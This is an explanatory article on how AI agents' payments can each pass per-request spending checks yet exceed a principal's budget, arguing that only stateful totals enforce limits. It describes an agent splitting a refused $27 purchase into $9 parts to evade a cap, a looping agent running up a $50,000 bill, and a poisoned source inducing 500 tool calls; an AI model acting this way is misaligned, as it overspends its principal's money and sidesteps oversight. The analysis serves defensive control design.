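# Aggregate violations in AI agent spending: when every payment passes its check and the total breaks the budget

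## How AI agents spend money and what a spending check sees

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, and some of those actions cost money. An agent might book a flight, pay a fraction of a cent for a database lookup, or accumulate charges for computing time. The money belongs to the agent's principal, the person or organisation that the agent works for and that sets its spending limits. Payment software commonly enforces those limits by checking each attempted payment separately against a few rules about the amount, the payee and the type of purchase. Payments that each pass this check can still add up to more than the principal meant to spend.

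### Agents, principals and requests

Most agents today consist of a large language model and ordinary software around it. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes how the two work together. The model generates an instruction, the software carries it out by calling a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to generate the next instruction. Once one of the tools can pay, any turn of this cycle may cost money, and no person has to be present between purchases.

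A request is one attempt by the agent to spend money through a purchase, a transfer, or a call to a service that charges by use. The payment software may refuse the request.

Having access to an account is different from having permission to spend a given sum from it. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, makes this distinction for software acting on behalf of people or organisations. Authentication establishes that the software has a usable credential. Budget authorization, as the draft calls it, is proof that the person or organisation gave the software limited authority to spend a specified amount. The draft is a proposal, not a standard, but the distinction is useful because an agent that overspends nearly always has a valid credential.

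### Cards, small payments and metered calls

The most familiar way for an agent to spend is with a card. Mercury, which provides business banking, now offers virtual cards for agents. A person creates the card, and the agent completes purchases without anyone approving each one, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*. The payments company Stripe has been more careful with consumers. Its Link wallet gives an agent a one-time card or payment token, but at launch the person had to review every spending request first. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Stripe wrote that it planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can spend without asking. If that plan holds, automatic limits will replace much of the approval that people now give themselves.

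Mastercard has Agent Pay for purchases on a consumer's behalf and Agent Pay for Machines for dealings between autonomous systems, as Umoh reported in *Mastercard wants AI agents to shop for you* in October 2026. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, a security study by Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), also lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Google's Agent Payments Protocol. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that a card network authorizes each interaction separately, and the overhead of repeating that step makes cards a poor fit for work that involves many tiny payments.

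Small automatic payments to online services fill that gap. A program pays for one article or one database query at a time, typically less than a dollar and sometimes a fraction of a cent, according to the trade publication Verdict. The protocol with the most traffic is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Buyers pay almost entirely in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar). In May 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, previewed a payment service for agents that it had built with Coinbase and Stripe (*Agents that transact*, 2026). AWS released the full service on 18 August (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026).

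It is uncertain how much agents buy this way, despite the list of corporate backers. Ling and colleagues report about 130 million x402 transactions in total by May 2026, but monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and has since fallen.

Agents also spend through metered calls to language models and cloud services, where the price depends on how much the agent uses. A model provider typically charges by the token (a fragment of a word), and nobody knows the exact number of tokens until the answer is complete. On an ordinary account, the provider adds the charge to a bill instead of taking payment immediately. The x402 protocol handles variable prices with a scheme named "upto", in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller deducts from it according to use. AWS supports the scheme for charging by the model call. When a spending check runs, the amount on the request may therefore be a maximum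 or an estimate, and the actual cost is known only later.

### One request from decision to settlement

Web servers answer every request with a three-digit status code, such as 404 for "not found". Code 402 means "Payment Required". Its designers intended it for digital cash or very small payments, but MDN's *402 Payment Required*, a reference page for web developers, still lists it as nonstandard and reserved for future use. The x402 protocol uses this code, and Coinbase's *HTTP 402* lists payments by AI agents among the main purposes.

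For example, a research agent gathering market data for its principal might find a useful file that costs $9. The steps below add a buyer-side check to the sequence in Coinbase's *How x402 Works*.

1. The model generates an instruction to fetch the file, and the agent's software sends the seller's server an ordinary web request.
2. The server answers with code 402 and its terms. Under the *x402 Specification v2* these include the amount, the asset, the payee's wallet address, the payment network and the time allowed for payment.
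3. The agent's software submits the proposed payment to a policy engine, the software that allows or refuses it.
4. If the engine allows the payment, the agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer $9 to that address. The authorisation has an expiry time and a random number that works only once, so that nobody can collect on it twice.
5. The agent sends its original request again, this time with the signed authorisation attached.
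6. The server checks the authorisation, either itself or through an outside service known as a facilitator.
7. The facilitator or the server submits the transfer to the blockchain, the shared ledger that records it. This is settlement, the point at which the money moves. The server then delivers the file with a receipt.

Step 3 is not part of the protocol. The specification lists "client-side budget management" as out of scope and leaves spending controls to whoever builds the agent or its wallet. Coinbase describes the design as stateless, meaning the exchange needs no session linking one payment to the next.

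The facilitator runs its own checks in step 6, and the specification's main scheme has six. The facilitator validates the signature, confirms that the wallet holds enough money, compares the amount with the price, checks the expiry time, matches the other terms and simulates the transfer. These checks protect the seller. Only the balance check depends on the agent's earlier spending, and it stops a payment only when the wallet holds too little to cover it.

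The pattern doesn't require cryptocurrency. The Machine Payments Protocol's *Protocol overview* describes a version of the 402 exchange that works with any payment network. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype modelled on UPI, India's system for instant bank payments, though without real bank settlement. The agent receives a 402 response with a reference number and a price, and sends both to a payment service that contains the policy engine. If the payment passes, the service returns a signed, short-lived, single-use token, which the agent presents when it retries the request.

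Card payments follow much the same order. The agent enters the card details at a shop, the shop asks for authorization, and the card issuer's rules run before the purchase goes through. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, Stripe's rules can decline a purchase before Stripe asks the business that issued the card to authorize it.

In all these designs, the policy engine is outside the language model, because the model may not follow a budget that the principal writes into its instructions. A rule in the payment software applies regardless of what the model generates.

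### Which facts the rules read

A per-request check allows or refuses a request based only on that request, not on earlier ones. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* documents one in unusual detail. Each policy is an ordered list of rules, and each rule accepts or rejects a transaction when all its conditions are true. The engine applies the first rule that matches. If no rule in the project's policy matches, the engine tries the policy for the individual account, and if no rule matches there either, it rejects the transaction.

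Coinbase's sample policy has two rules. One accepts any transaction of up to 1 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), and the other accepts up to 2 ether to one named address. A payment of 1.5 ether to any other address fits neither rule, so the engine refuses it unless the account's own policy allows it. Ten payments of 1 ether to that same address each fit the first rule, though they total 10 ether.

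Four kinds of rule cover most of what principals set.

| Rule | What the engine compares | Fact it reads from or about the request |
|---|---|---|
| Amount cap | The amount with a fixed maximum | The value of this payment |
| Approved payees | The recipient with a list | The payee's address or merchant identifier |
| Category | The type of business with a list | The merchant's category |
| Hours | The present time with a permitted period | The clock when the request arrives |

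The amount cap is the simplest rule. Coinbase's version compares the transaction's "value" field with a number. To apply a dollar cap to a payment in another asset, the engine also has to look outside the request for the asset's market price, but it still does not look at past payments. The names of these rules can wrongly suggest a budget. For example, the "USD spend limit" in Coinbase's *EVM Policies*, a page of samples for Ethereum-type blockchains, accepts any transaction worth $100 or less, no matter how many the agent requests.

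A payee rule checks the address in the "to" field against a list. The list may contain the only permitted recipients, or it may contain forbidden ones, with all others permitted.

Category rules are mostly used with cards. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a travel-booking agent whose card should work at airlines and hotels but not in restaurants or shops. The rule checks only the merchant's type of business, not the item. Umoh mentions an agent that stays within its budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date. A category rule would also allow that purchase, because the agent was supposed to spend at airlines.

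A rule on hours lets an agent pay only at certain times, such as during the working day. The check depends only on when a request arrives, so two requests a minute apart will nearly always get the same result.

Stripe's controls can also check the merchant's country, and Coinbase's can check the payment network, the function a transaction calls and the arguments it passes. A principal can therefore describe an acceptable payment very precisely, but these rules still apply to one payment at a time. Stripe also accepts daily, weekly or monthly limits. These require a stored total of earlier spending, so they are not per-request checks, even though a business sets them in the same place as the amount cap.

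### The research agent's twelve payments

The research agent's principal allows it to spend no more than $10 on any payment, $100 in a day and $1,000 in a month. The prototype by Uddin and colleagues uses the same per-payment and daily limits. Suppose the policy engine checks each payment against the $10 cap, a list of approved data sellers, the category "data services" and a period of permitted hours. The daily and monthly budgets are in the principal's instructions, but the engine has no rule that adds payments together.

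One morning the agent needs twelve files from an approved seller, at $9 each. The engine allows the first request because $9 is under the cap, the seller is on the list, the category is right, and purchases are allowed at that time, 10:30 a.m. The next ten requests also pass, bringing the day's spending to $99, a dollar under the budget.

The twelfth request has the same amount, payee and category as the first, and it also arrives within permitted hours. The engine allows it because it must treat like requests alike. The total is now $108, which is $8 over the daily budget. The agent had already spent $99 before this request, but none of the fields the rules read contain that figure.

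This can happen even when nobody misbehaves. The seller charged its normal price, the agent may have needed every file, and the engine applied its rules correctly all twelve times.

The agent can exceed its monthly budget in the same way without ever exceeding its daily budget. Eleven files a day cost $99, so ten days cost $990. On the eleventh day, the first file brings the month's total to $999 and the second brings it to $1,008, although the agent has spent only $18 that day.

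## What counts as an aggregate violation

The research agent's twelve $9 payments are an aggregate violation. A set of requests counts as one when it meets three conditions:

1. Every request in the set passes its per-request check.
2. No check malfunctions. Each rule reads the right facts and gives the answer that its author intended.
3. The amounts add up to more than a limit that the principal set on the whole.

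In symbols, suppose the agent makes n requests for amounts a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the check correctly allows all of them, and the principal's limit is L. The third condition is then

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ > L

where the sum takes in whatever spending L covers, such as a day's or a task's. For the twelve files, the sum is $108 and L is $100.

The first condition rules out payments that somebody pushed through after the engine refused them. The second rules out ordinary bugs, which played no part in the twelve payments. If the engine misread a $90 price as $9 and allowed the payment, for example, a programmer could prevent the next one by correcting the rule.

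The third condition rules out bills that are merely large. A principal who never set a limit on total spending may be horrified by the bill, but the agent has not exceeded a limit. This condition matters in practice because news reports about runaway agents often leave out whether anyone had set a limit.

The limit can be set outside the payment software. The research agent's daily budget was only in its instructions, and a company might keep a budget in a contract or a purchasing policy. If only limits in the software counted, the twelve payments would not be a violation, and the principal would surely disagree with that.

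It is also hard to single out one payment as the violation. The twelfth took the total over $100 only because it came last. The agent could have paid for the twelve files in any order, and leaving out any one of them would have kept the total at $99.

### The four types in Kurady and colleagues' taxonomy

The same pattern occurs outside payments. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in chains of AI agents that handle work such as insurance applications. The paper defines a compositional policy violation as one in which every step does its job correctly and satisfies its own policy, but the workflow as a whole violates the policy that governs it. It distinguishes this from a race condition, in which processes running at the same time interfere with each other. A compositional violation can happen even when the steps run strictly one after another,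 as the agent's payments did.

They divide these violations into four types, two of which have little to do with sums of money. In authority creep, a series of small changes to a case alters who has to decide it. In their example, an insurer requires escalation of any application with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines, and the software finds four. In separate steps, it then establishes that two listed locations are the same property, matches a loss to a claim already on file, and judges a discrepancy in floor area too small to matter. Any one of these changes would leave three exceptions, still enough for escalation, but together they leave one, so the application goes through without escalation.

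In context collapse, a case loses information because each step passes on an accurate but shorter summary of the file it received. In the example, the insurer's intake software records five facts that together support referring the application for closer review. One summary keeps the size of an earlier loss but drops the note that the loss was still under investigation. The human underwriter receives a file with only one of the five facts, reads it carefully and approves the application.

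Threshold laundering and cumulative sum violation both involve a quantity that grows past a limit. In threshold laundering, a step checks the quantity correctly, but too early. For example, suppose an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 in losses over the past five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the losses to $285,000, but no step applies the rule again.

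The cumulative sum violation is the type closest to an aggregate violation. Kurady and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend at most $250 in a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90, each below $100, but together they cost $270, $20 over the daily limit. The agent has a check for single purchases but none that compares the total with $250.

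This is the same as the twelve-file case, but with different numbers. However, Kurady and colleagues also apply the term outside spending, as when a loan application's income, requested amount and debt ratio each pass their own tests, but a risk score that combines them would exceed the lender's threshold for referral. "Aggregate violation" is narrower and covers only sums of money.

The purchasing example is arithmetic and doesn't need an experiment, but Kurady and colleagues report no experiments for their other claims either. They constructed all their cases. They don't measure how often such violations happen or test their proposed detector, which would examine complete records instead of single steps. They conclude that compositional violations "are not edge cases", which may be true, but the paper contains no evidence for it.

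Three of the four authors also give email addresses at runctrl.ai, a commercial-looking domain whose name suggests a product for controlling software runs. They may therefore have a commercial interest in companies worrying about this problem. That doesn't weaken the definition, which anyone can check by hand, but the claim about frequency needs independent support.

### Large single payments and early checks

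A single payment can break a budget. The $10 cap would stop the research agent from buying a $150 file, but if the principal had mistakenly set the cap at $200, the payment would pass and exceed the $100 daily budget.

Read literally, the three conditions also cover this case, with n equal to 1, but it is better to exclude it by requiring that no request in the set exceeds the limit alone. The principal can prevent the $150 payment by lowering the cap, because the problem is visible in the amount of that one request. The twelve $9 payments passed even though the cap was already only a tenth of the daily budget.

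Metered services can also produce a single oversized charge. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes an attack in which someone adds an instruction to an ordinary question, telling the model to examine its reasoning from every possible angle before it answers. The model then generates far more text than the question needed, and the customer pays for it. A limit on the length of a single answer would restrain this charge.

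Checking a total too early is harder to distinguish from an aggregate violation because the two overlap. Suppose the research agent's software does add up each day's spending, and the total so far is $95. The agent requests a metered model call estimated to cost $4, and the software allows it because the new total would be $99. The answer is longer than expected, so the call costs $8 and the day's spending reaches $103.

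All three conditions hold here. Both the estimate and the final charge were below the $10 cap, nothing malfunctioned, and the total exceeded the budget. This is therefore an aggregate violation, but its cause differs from that of the twelve files, where no software checked the total. In Kurady and colleagues' terms, the metered call is threshold laundering and the twelve files are a cumulative sum violation.

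Threshold laundering and cumulative sum violations are treated separately because they need different repairs. For threshold laundering, the software should apply its existing rule again to the final figure. For a cumulative sum violation, somebody has to add a rule about the total, because no step has one. The first repair works well for an insurer, which can still stop an application before it issues a quote, but less well for spending. Once a provider has charged $8 for a finished answer, checking the total again can only show that the money has been spent.

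An early check can also fail with only one payment. If the estimate for a call is $9 and the final charge is $14, the agent has broken its $10 cap, and you can see this without adding any payments together.

### Splitting a payment on purpose

People have long broken large transactions into small ones to avoid rules. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $27,000 in cash might try to avoid the report by making three deposits of $9,000. This is called structuring, and it is a federal offence under 31 U.S.C. 5324 when the person does it to evade the report.

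Kurady and colleagues cite this statute as a precedent for their cumulative sum violation. The two are similar in that three ordinary-looking deposits become a problem only when considered together. But an aggregate violation requires only that the total exceed a limit, whatever the purpose of the payments. Structuring requires an intent to avoid the bank's report, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every day because the shop takes in that much isn't structuring. The $10,000 threshold also doesn't limit the total, since people may deposit as much cash as they like provided the bank reports it.

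Public procurement has a similar rule against split purchases. Governments usually require more competition for large contracts than for small ones, so an official could favour a supplier by dividing one large order into several small ones. US federal law prohibits dividing a purchase in order to use the simpler procedures for smaller contracts, so whether a split is a violation again depends on the reason for it.

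The European Union's 2014 procurement directive puts more weight on the result. A public buyer may not subdivide a purchase with the effect of keeping it outside the directive, unless objective reasons justify the division. This rule is closer to a ban on aggregate violations, but the authorities still have to decide whether the separate orders were parts of one purchase. That question doesn't matter for a budget, because twelve unrelated files at $9 each exceed a $100 budget just as twelve parts of the same dataset would at that price.

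Splitting a purchase and committing an aggregate violation can each happen without the other. Suppose a seller offers the research agent a dataset for $27, and the policy engine rejects the payment because of the $10 cap. The model then generates instructions to buy the dataset in three parts at $9 each, and all three payments pass. The agent has got around the cap, and the principal may well object, but the day's spending is only $27, so there is no aggregate violation. In the twelve-file example, the agent breaks the budget without splitting anything. An agent that bought a $108 dataset in twelve parts would both split a purchase and break the budget.

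A definition without intent is easier to apply to AI agents. People disagree about whether a language model can intend to evade a rule, and the text the model generated before a purchase may not settle what caused the purchase. To check whether the agent exceeded $100, an auditor needs only the amounts, the dates and the limit. Kurady and colleagues similarly concentrate on violations that arise through ordinary operation, which they contrast with attacks in which someone deliberately breaks a forbidden plan into harmless-looking pieces.

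### Bills that outsiders run up

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an outsider makes the victim pay for a large amount of a metered service. The name adapts "denial of service", an attack that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. A denial-of-wallet attack harms the victim financially, and the service may keep working throughout.

In the version SC Media describes, an attacker uses a stolen API key, a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to an online service. The attacker sends many requests to a language model that charges by the token, and the provider bills the key's owner. OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, counts this as a form of "unbounded consumption", a category that rose from tenth on its 2025 list of the main risks for language-model applications to sixth in 2026.

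OWASP also describes a case that is very close to an aggregate violation and needs no attacker. In a long conversation with a model, the cost of each turn rises from about $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, because the model reprocesses the whole conversation each time. No single request exceeds its budget, but many long sessions together cost hundreds of dollars. This would be an aggregate violation if the principal had set a $100 limit on all the sessions combined, but without such a limit it is only unbounded consumption.

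An attacker can also cause an aggregate violation through the principal's own agent. The security company Forcepoint simulated this with a research assistant instructed to investigate related topics. A poisoned source gave it an inflated list of topics, and the assistant made 500 tool calls at a simulated $0.02 each, or $10 in total. Forcepoint chose the price and the 500-call maximum for the demonstration, so the $10 is not an estimate of what a real attack would cost. A second assistant completed one call under a call budget, a limit on how far it could follow one topic into another, and an automatic stop if the number of tasks grew suddenly.

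The first assistant had no call budget, so its 500 calls broke no limit. They would have been an aggregate violation if the whole task had a $5 budget and only individual calls were checked. The attacker meant to cause the spending, but the principal's own assistant made the calls, and the principal allowed each lookup of that kind.

Forcepoint's researchers draw a similar distinction between attacks and overspending. According to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, they say a badly configured automation or a long session can run up costs by accident, while attackers may do so on purpose.

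Security companies sometimes also distinguish attacks by intent. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam explains that CrowdStrike separates LLMJacking, in which attackers take over a company's access to language models for their own use, from Cost Harvesting, in which they deliberately generate activity to increase the company's bill. Both could produce the same number of calls and the same charges, so investigators would have to learn what the attackers wanted to name the attack correctly.

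### The accounting agent

Two incidents from 2026 in which small charges added up to large bills are a useful test of the definition. Mandiant, a security business owned by Google, described the first in a September report on AI risk. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

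That is roughly $3 a call, at more than four calls a second. In a company blog post about the same incident, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) adds that the trouble began with a corrupted empty value in a financial-services firm's ledger. A formatting tool failed to handle the record, and the agent kept trying to correct it.

The incident looks a lot like an aggregate violation, because the calls were on average cheap enough to pass the research agent's $10 cap and only their total cost was remarkable. Whether it was one depends on the limits the firm had set, and Help Net Security mentions no limit on a single call, an hour's charges or the total. It is also unclear whether anything checked the cost of each call before the agent made it.

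Churchill argues that the missing control was a ceiling that stops the agent before the next call. If the firm had set no budget anywhere, the case fails the third condition and isn't an aggregate violation, because the agent had no limit to exceed. But if a company policy had allowed the agent $1,000 a month for cloud services and the software had checked only individual calls, the same 15,000 calls would have been an aggregate violation at fifty times the budget. At the average rate of spending, the agent would have used up the $1,000 in just over a minute.

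### The stolen keys

Google's threat researchers and Mandiant described the second incident in a report on LLMJacking. The report came out on 2 November 2026, according to *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), an article on the Polish business site Infor.pl. An attacker used stolen API keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* reports that the attacker was supplying Jet Night, an underground service that sold unlimited access to models for about $60 a month.

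The calls cost just under $2 each on average, less than the accounting agent's calls. Providers also treat calls made with a stolen key as normal use and bill the customer for them, as Infor.pl explains. Someone who saw only the list of charges might therefore put the two incidents in the same category.

The stolen-key calls were not an aggregate violation. The keys worked, but their owner had never allowed the attacker to spend anything. A simple way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that only one of the charges had happened. The research agent's principal would have no complaint about one $9 file, and the financial-services firm would probably not have minded one $3 call. The owner of the stolen keys had reason to object to the first $2 call.

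People group these cases together partly because a limit on total spending would reduce the damage in both, no matter who is making the calls or why. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google's researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, names "limitless scaling by default" as one cause of such losses. Alerts about individual requests offer much less protection. Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts.

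## Why a check of single requests cannot enforce a total

A per-request check cannot hold an agent to a budget, no matter how its author writes the rules. The proof is short and rests on four premises:

1. The check gives the same answer to the same request, whatever the agent has already bought.
2. It allows at least one request that costs money. Call the price of that request p.
3. The agent can repeat the request as often as it likes.
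4. The budget B is a finite sum.

Since the check ignores earlier purchases, it allows every copy of a request if it allows one. After n copies the agent has spent np, and

np > B whenever n > B/p.

A check without memory can therefore refuse every request that costs money, or it can permit unlimited spending. It has no third option.

For the research agent, p is $9 and the daily budget B is $100, so B/p is about 11.1 and the twelfth payment exceeds the budget. Suppose the agent makes two payments a second, less than half the rate of the accounting agent's calls. It then exceeds the daily budget 5.5 seconds after the first payment and the $1,000 monthly budget within a minute.

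Lowering the cap on each payment only raises the number of payments needed to exceed the budget. With a $1 cap, the agent can exceed $100 by making 101 payments of $1, which takes 50 seconds. With a one-cent cap, it needs 10,001 payments, which take about 83 minutes. Both caps would also block useful purchases, such as a $9 file, without limiting the total.

A rule on hours complicates the proof slightly, because the same request can pass at 10:30 a.m. and fail at midnight. It also limits total spending, because an agent can make only so many payments before the permitted period ends. But in an eight-hour day, an agent making two $9 payments a second could make 57,600 payments and spend $518,400. To keep the agent within $100 this way, the principal would have to allow purchases for only about five seconds a day, and a faster agent could still exceed the limit.

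### More accurate checks

The policy engine could use a classifier, software that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, to judge from a file's description whether the task needs it. That could save money by preventing useless purchases, but it wouldn't enforce the budget. The first and twelfth files needed different answers, and a check that sees only the amount, payee and category must get one of them wrong.

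The files presumably had different names, but a classifier that refused the twelfth by name would also refuse it on a day when the agent asked for it first and had the whole $100 left. More generally, Kurady and colleagues argue that more accurate monitoring of single steps cannot detect this kind of violation, because no single step contains the evidence.

Refusing some requests at random doesn't help either. If a check refused nine requests out of ten, the agent would need 120 attempts on average to get twelve payments through, which would take about a minute at two attempts a second. The same problem affects limits on things other than money. In a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), local checks approved every action while a group of agents exceeded a shared risk limit by up to 48 times.

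### Controls that seem to work without memory

Some familiar controls appear to judge one payment at a time but still stop an agent at a total. They can do this because they store information about earlier payments, so the premise that the same request always gets the same answer doesn't hold for them.

A prepaid balance can enforce a total. If the principal puts $100 in the agent's wallet and buying eleven files reduces it to $1, the twelfth payment fails. The wallet may keep no list of purchases, but its balance is $100 minus everything the agent has spent, and this budget needs no other record. Token allowances, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a way to delegate spending on a blockchain, can work similarly. The owner approves a maximum amount, and under the usual Ethereum standard each transfer reduces what remains.

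A wallet's balance enforces a budget only if whoever refills the wallet also tracks the total added. Suppose someone tops it up to $100 every morning. The agent stays within its daily budget but can exceed its monthly budget by the eleventh day. A wallet that refills automatically whenever it runs low doesn't enforce any total.

Single-use permissions can stop an agent from repeating a request, but only if the payment software records which permissions the agent has used. If the principal issues ten, each good for one payment of up to $10, the agent can spend at most $100, as long as somebody stops issuing them after the tenth. The single-use tokens in the prototype by Uddin and colleagues don't limit the total, because the payment service issues a new one whenever a payment passes.

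The policy engine can also look up past spending directly. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies for the same transfer. One compares the amount in the request with a cap, while the other looks up the team's spending so far and its limit. Uddin and colleagues' daily limit is the second type, because their software calculates the day's spending from stored payment records.

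A control that checks requests against a stored total includes the payment records as well as the rule. The rule has no memory of its own, because it always gives the same answer for the same request and stored total. But the total comes from the payment records, not the request. When the agent asks for its twelfth file, the rule reads a total of $99 instead of zero, so it can give a different answer.

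### A person who approves each payment

A person who approves every payment might keep an agent within a $100 budget, because they can remember earlier payments. They might well notice that a twelfth $9 file would exceed it. But they would have to keep count through 101 approvals if the files cost $1 each, and through 10,001 if they cost one cent each. Human memory is therefore least reliable for the tiny payments that agents are supposed to be good at making.

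A person who loses count of the payments and judges each one only by what the screen shows is also a per-request check, so the proof applies to them as it does to software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem with approving agents' actions, because the action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Older permission screens already had the problem that few users read or understood them.

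The evidence about repeated approvals is discouraging, although none of it comes from a test of budgets. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-approval condition approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) that appeared in permission prompts. Each of those actions was objectionable on its own. I expect people to miss the twelfth file more often, because it is objectionable only in combination with the previous eleven.

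People also stop reviewing when they get too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer who is tired by the three-hundredth routine approval and keeps clicking "Approve", while a reviewer who gets only five requests reads them carefully.

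*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often, so they haven't necessarily stopped paying attention. Still, a series of approvals is weak evidence that the principal has kept track of the total or wants to exceed it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference.

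A better prompt would show that the agent has spent $99 today and that this payment would bring the total to $108. The software would keep the total, so the person could make a sensible decision without remembering the earlier payments.

### Budgets as safety properties

In principle, a check can enforce a total if it remembers earlier payments. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains why through its study of execution monitoring, in which a mechanism monitors a program as it runs and stops it before it breaks a policy. Firewalls work this way, and so does a policy engine that checks each payment before the wallet signs it.

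Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce only policies with three features. Here a "run" is the sequence of steps a program takes, such as an agent's payments in a day.

- The mechanism can judge a run without comparing it with other runs that might have happened. A budget passes this test because the amounts in the run are enough.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it. If payments only add to the total, an agent that has spent $108 can never get back under $100.
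- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. The research agent's violation shows up at the twelfth.

A policy with these features is a safety property, which roughly means that a specified bad thing never happens. Here the bad thing is a total above $100.

Refunds complicate this. Suppose the principal cares only about net spending at midnight. An agent that has spent $108 by noon might still return a $9 file and finish the day at $99, but the monitor can't determine at noon whether the refund will come. The practical solution is to enforce a stricter rule, that the total may never exceed $100. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, though it blocks some acceptable runs.

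Schneider describes a monitor as a security automaton, an imaginary machine that is always in one of a set of states. Each step the program is about to take is an input. If the machine has a move for that input from its current state, the program may proceed and the machine goes to its next state. Otherwise, the monitor stops the program. One of his example automata forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read".

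For the research agent's daily budget, the state can be the number of cents spent so far, starting from zero. If the state is s and the agent requests a payment of a cents, the rule is

- if s + a ≤ 10,000, allow the payment and change the state to s + a;
- otherwise, refuse it.

After eleven files the state is 9,900. A twelfth would raise it to 10,800, so the machine rejects that file. A per-request check is the same machine with only one state, so allowing a payment doesn't change its state, and it can't keep a running total.

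Schneider's monitors stop the whole program, but he shows that they can enforce exactly the same policies if they may instead report the refusal and let the program continue. An agent can therefore keep working after the engine refuses a payment.

A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the step that would violate it. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can measure the wait, but it can't enforce the limit because it can't stop time. Similarly, a policy engine can't prevent a charge that a provider has already made for a finished model call.

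### How much memory a budget needs

The budget machine has 10,001 possible states, from zero to 10,000 cents. A computer can store any of these in 14 bits, which is less than two bytes. If the agent pays in USDC, which divides a dollar into a million units, the $100 budget needs 27 bits. The software can enforce this limit without keeping a list of purchases, although the principal will probably want one for other reasons.

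The machine needs a separate state for each possible total within the budget if it is to allow every payment that fits and no others. Suppose the budget is $100 and the machine used the same state for $40 spent and $41 spent. Another $60 in payments would fit the budget after $40 but break it after $41. The machine would treat both cases alike, so it would get one wrong.

With the $10 cap in place, the engine could keep the total within $100 just by counting payments and stopping after ten, which takes only 11 states. But this would stop the research agent at $90, when the agent could still afford an eleventh file.

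Some safety properties Schneider mentions require a sum that "grows without bound", which no real computer could store forever. A fixed budget avoids this problem because the machine blocks any payment that would take the total past the limit. If a principal wants both a daily and a monthly budget, the machine needs two totals and some way to tell when to reset them, which is still very little data.

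The kind of memory matters as well as the amount. In history-based access control, what a program may do next depends on what it has already done. Basin (2012) includes such policies among those that Schneider's monitors can enforce. Agent software is starting to use the same idea. For example, the policy engine *Sapien* (2026) keeps the results of earlier tool calls for later checks.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranked policies by how much history a monitor must keep to enforce them. The lowest rank needs only a monitor with one state, which he calls memoryless, and the highest needs a monitor that keeps the complete history. Between these he studied "shallow" histories, which record which events have happened but not their order or how often each occurred.

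A shallow history is enough for some real policies. Under the Chinese Wall policy, for example, a consultant who has seen one bank's confidential files may not open a competing bank's. The monitor needs to know only whose files the consultant has opened, not how often.

Whether spending stays within a budget depends on how often a purchase is repeated. Suppose the monitor records every purchase from the seller as "paid $9 for a file". The first purchase adds that event to its history, and later ones add nothing new. The monitor can refuse the second purchase, or it can allow the second and every later one, but it can't stop after eleven. This is a small improvement on a memoryless check, which can't stop after one.

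A monitor that keeps only a shallow history can enforce a total if every payment has its own number. Fong points out that a shallow history becomes as powerful as a complete one when each event includes its position in the sequence. Twelve numbered payments are twelve different events, so the monitor can add up their amounts. The random number in each x402 authorisation would also keep the payments distinct. But the record then grows with every purchase, while a running total stays the same size.

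### Permissions that change with use

In traditional access control, using a permission doesn't use it up. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, trace this to the access matrix, a table of who may do what to which object. A right in that table "enables repeated access until it is explicitly revoked", and the impossibility proof relies on that repetition. This is safe for reading a document, since the hundredth reading usually does no more harm than the first, but each payment reduces what is left of the budget.

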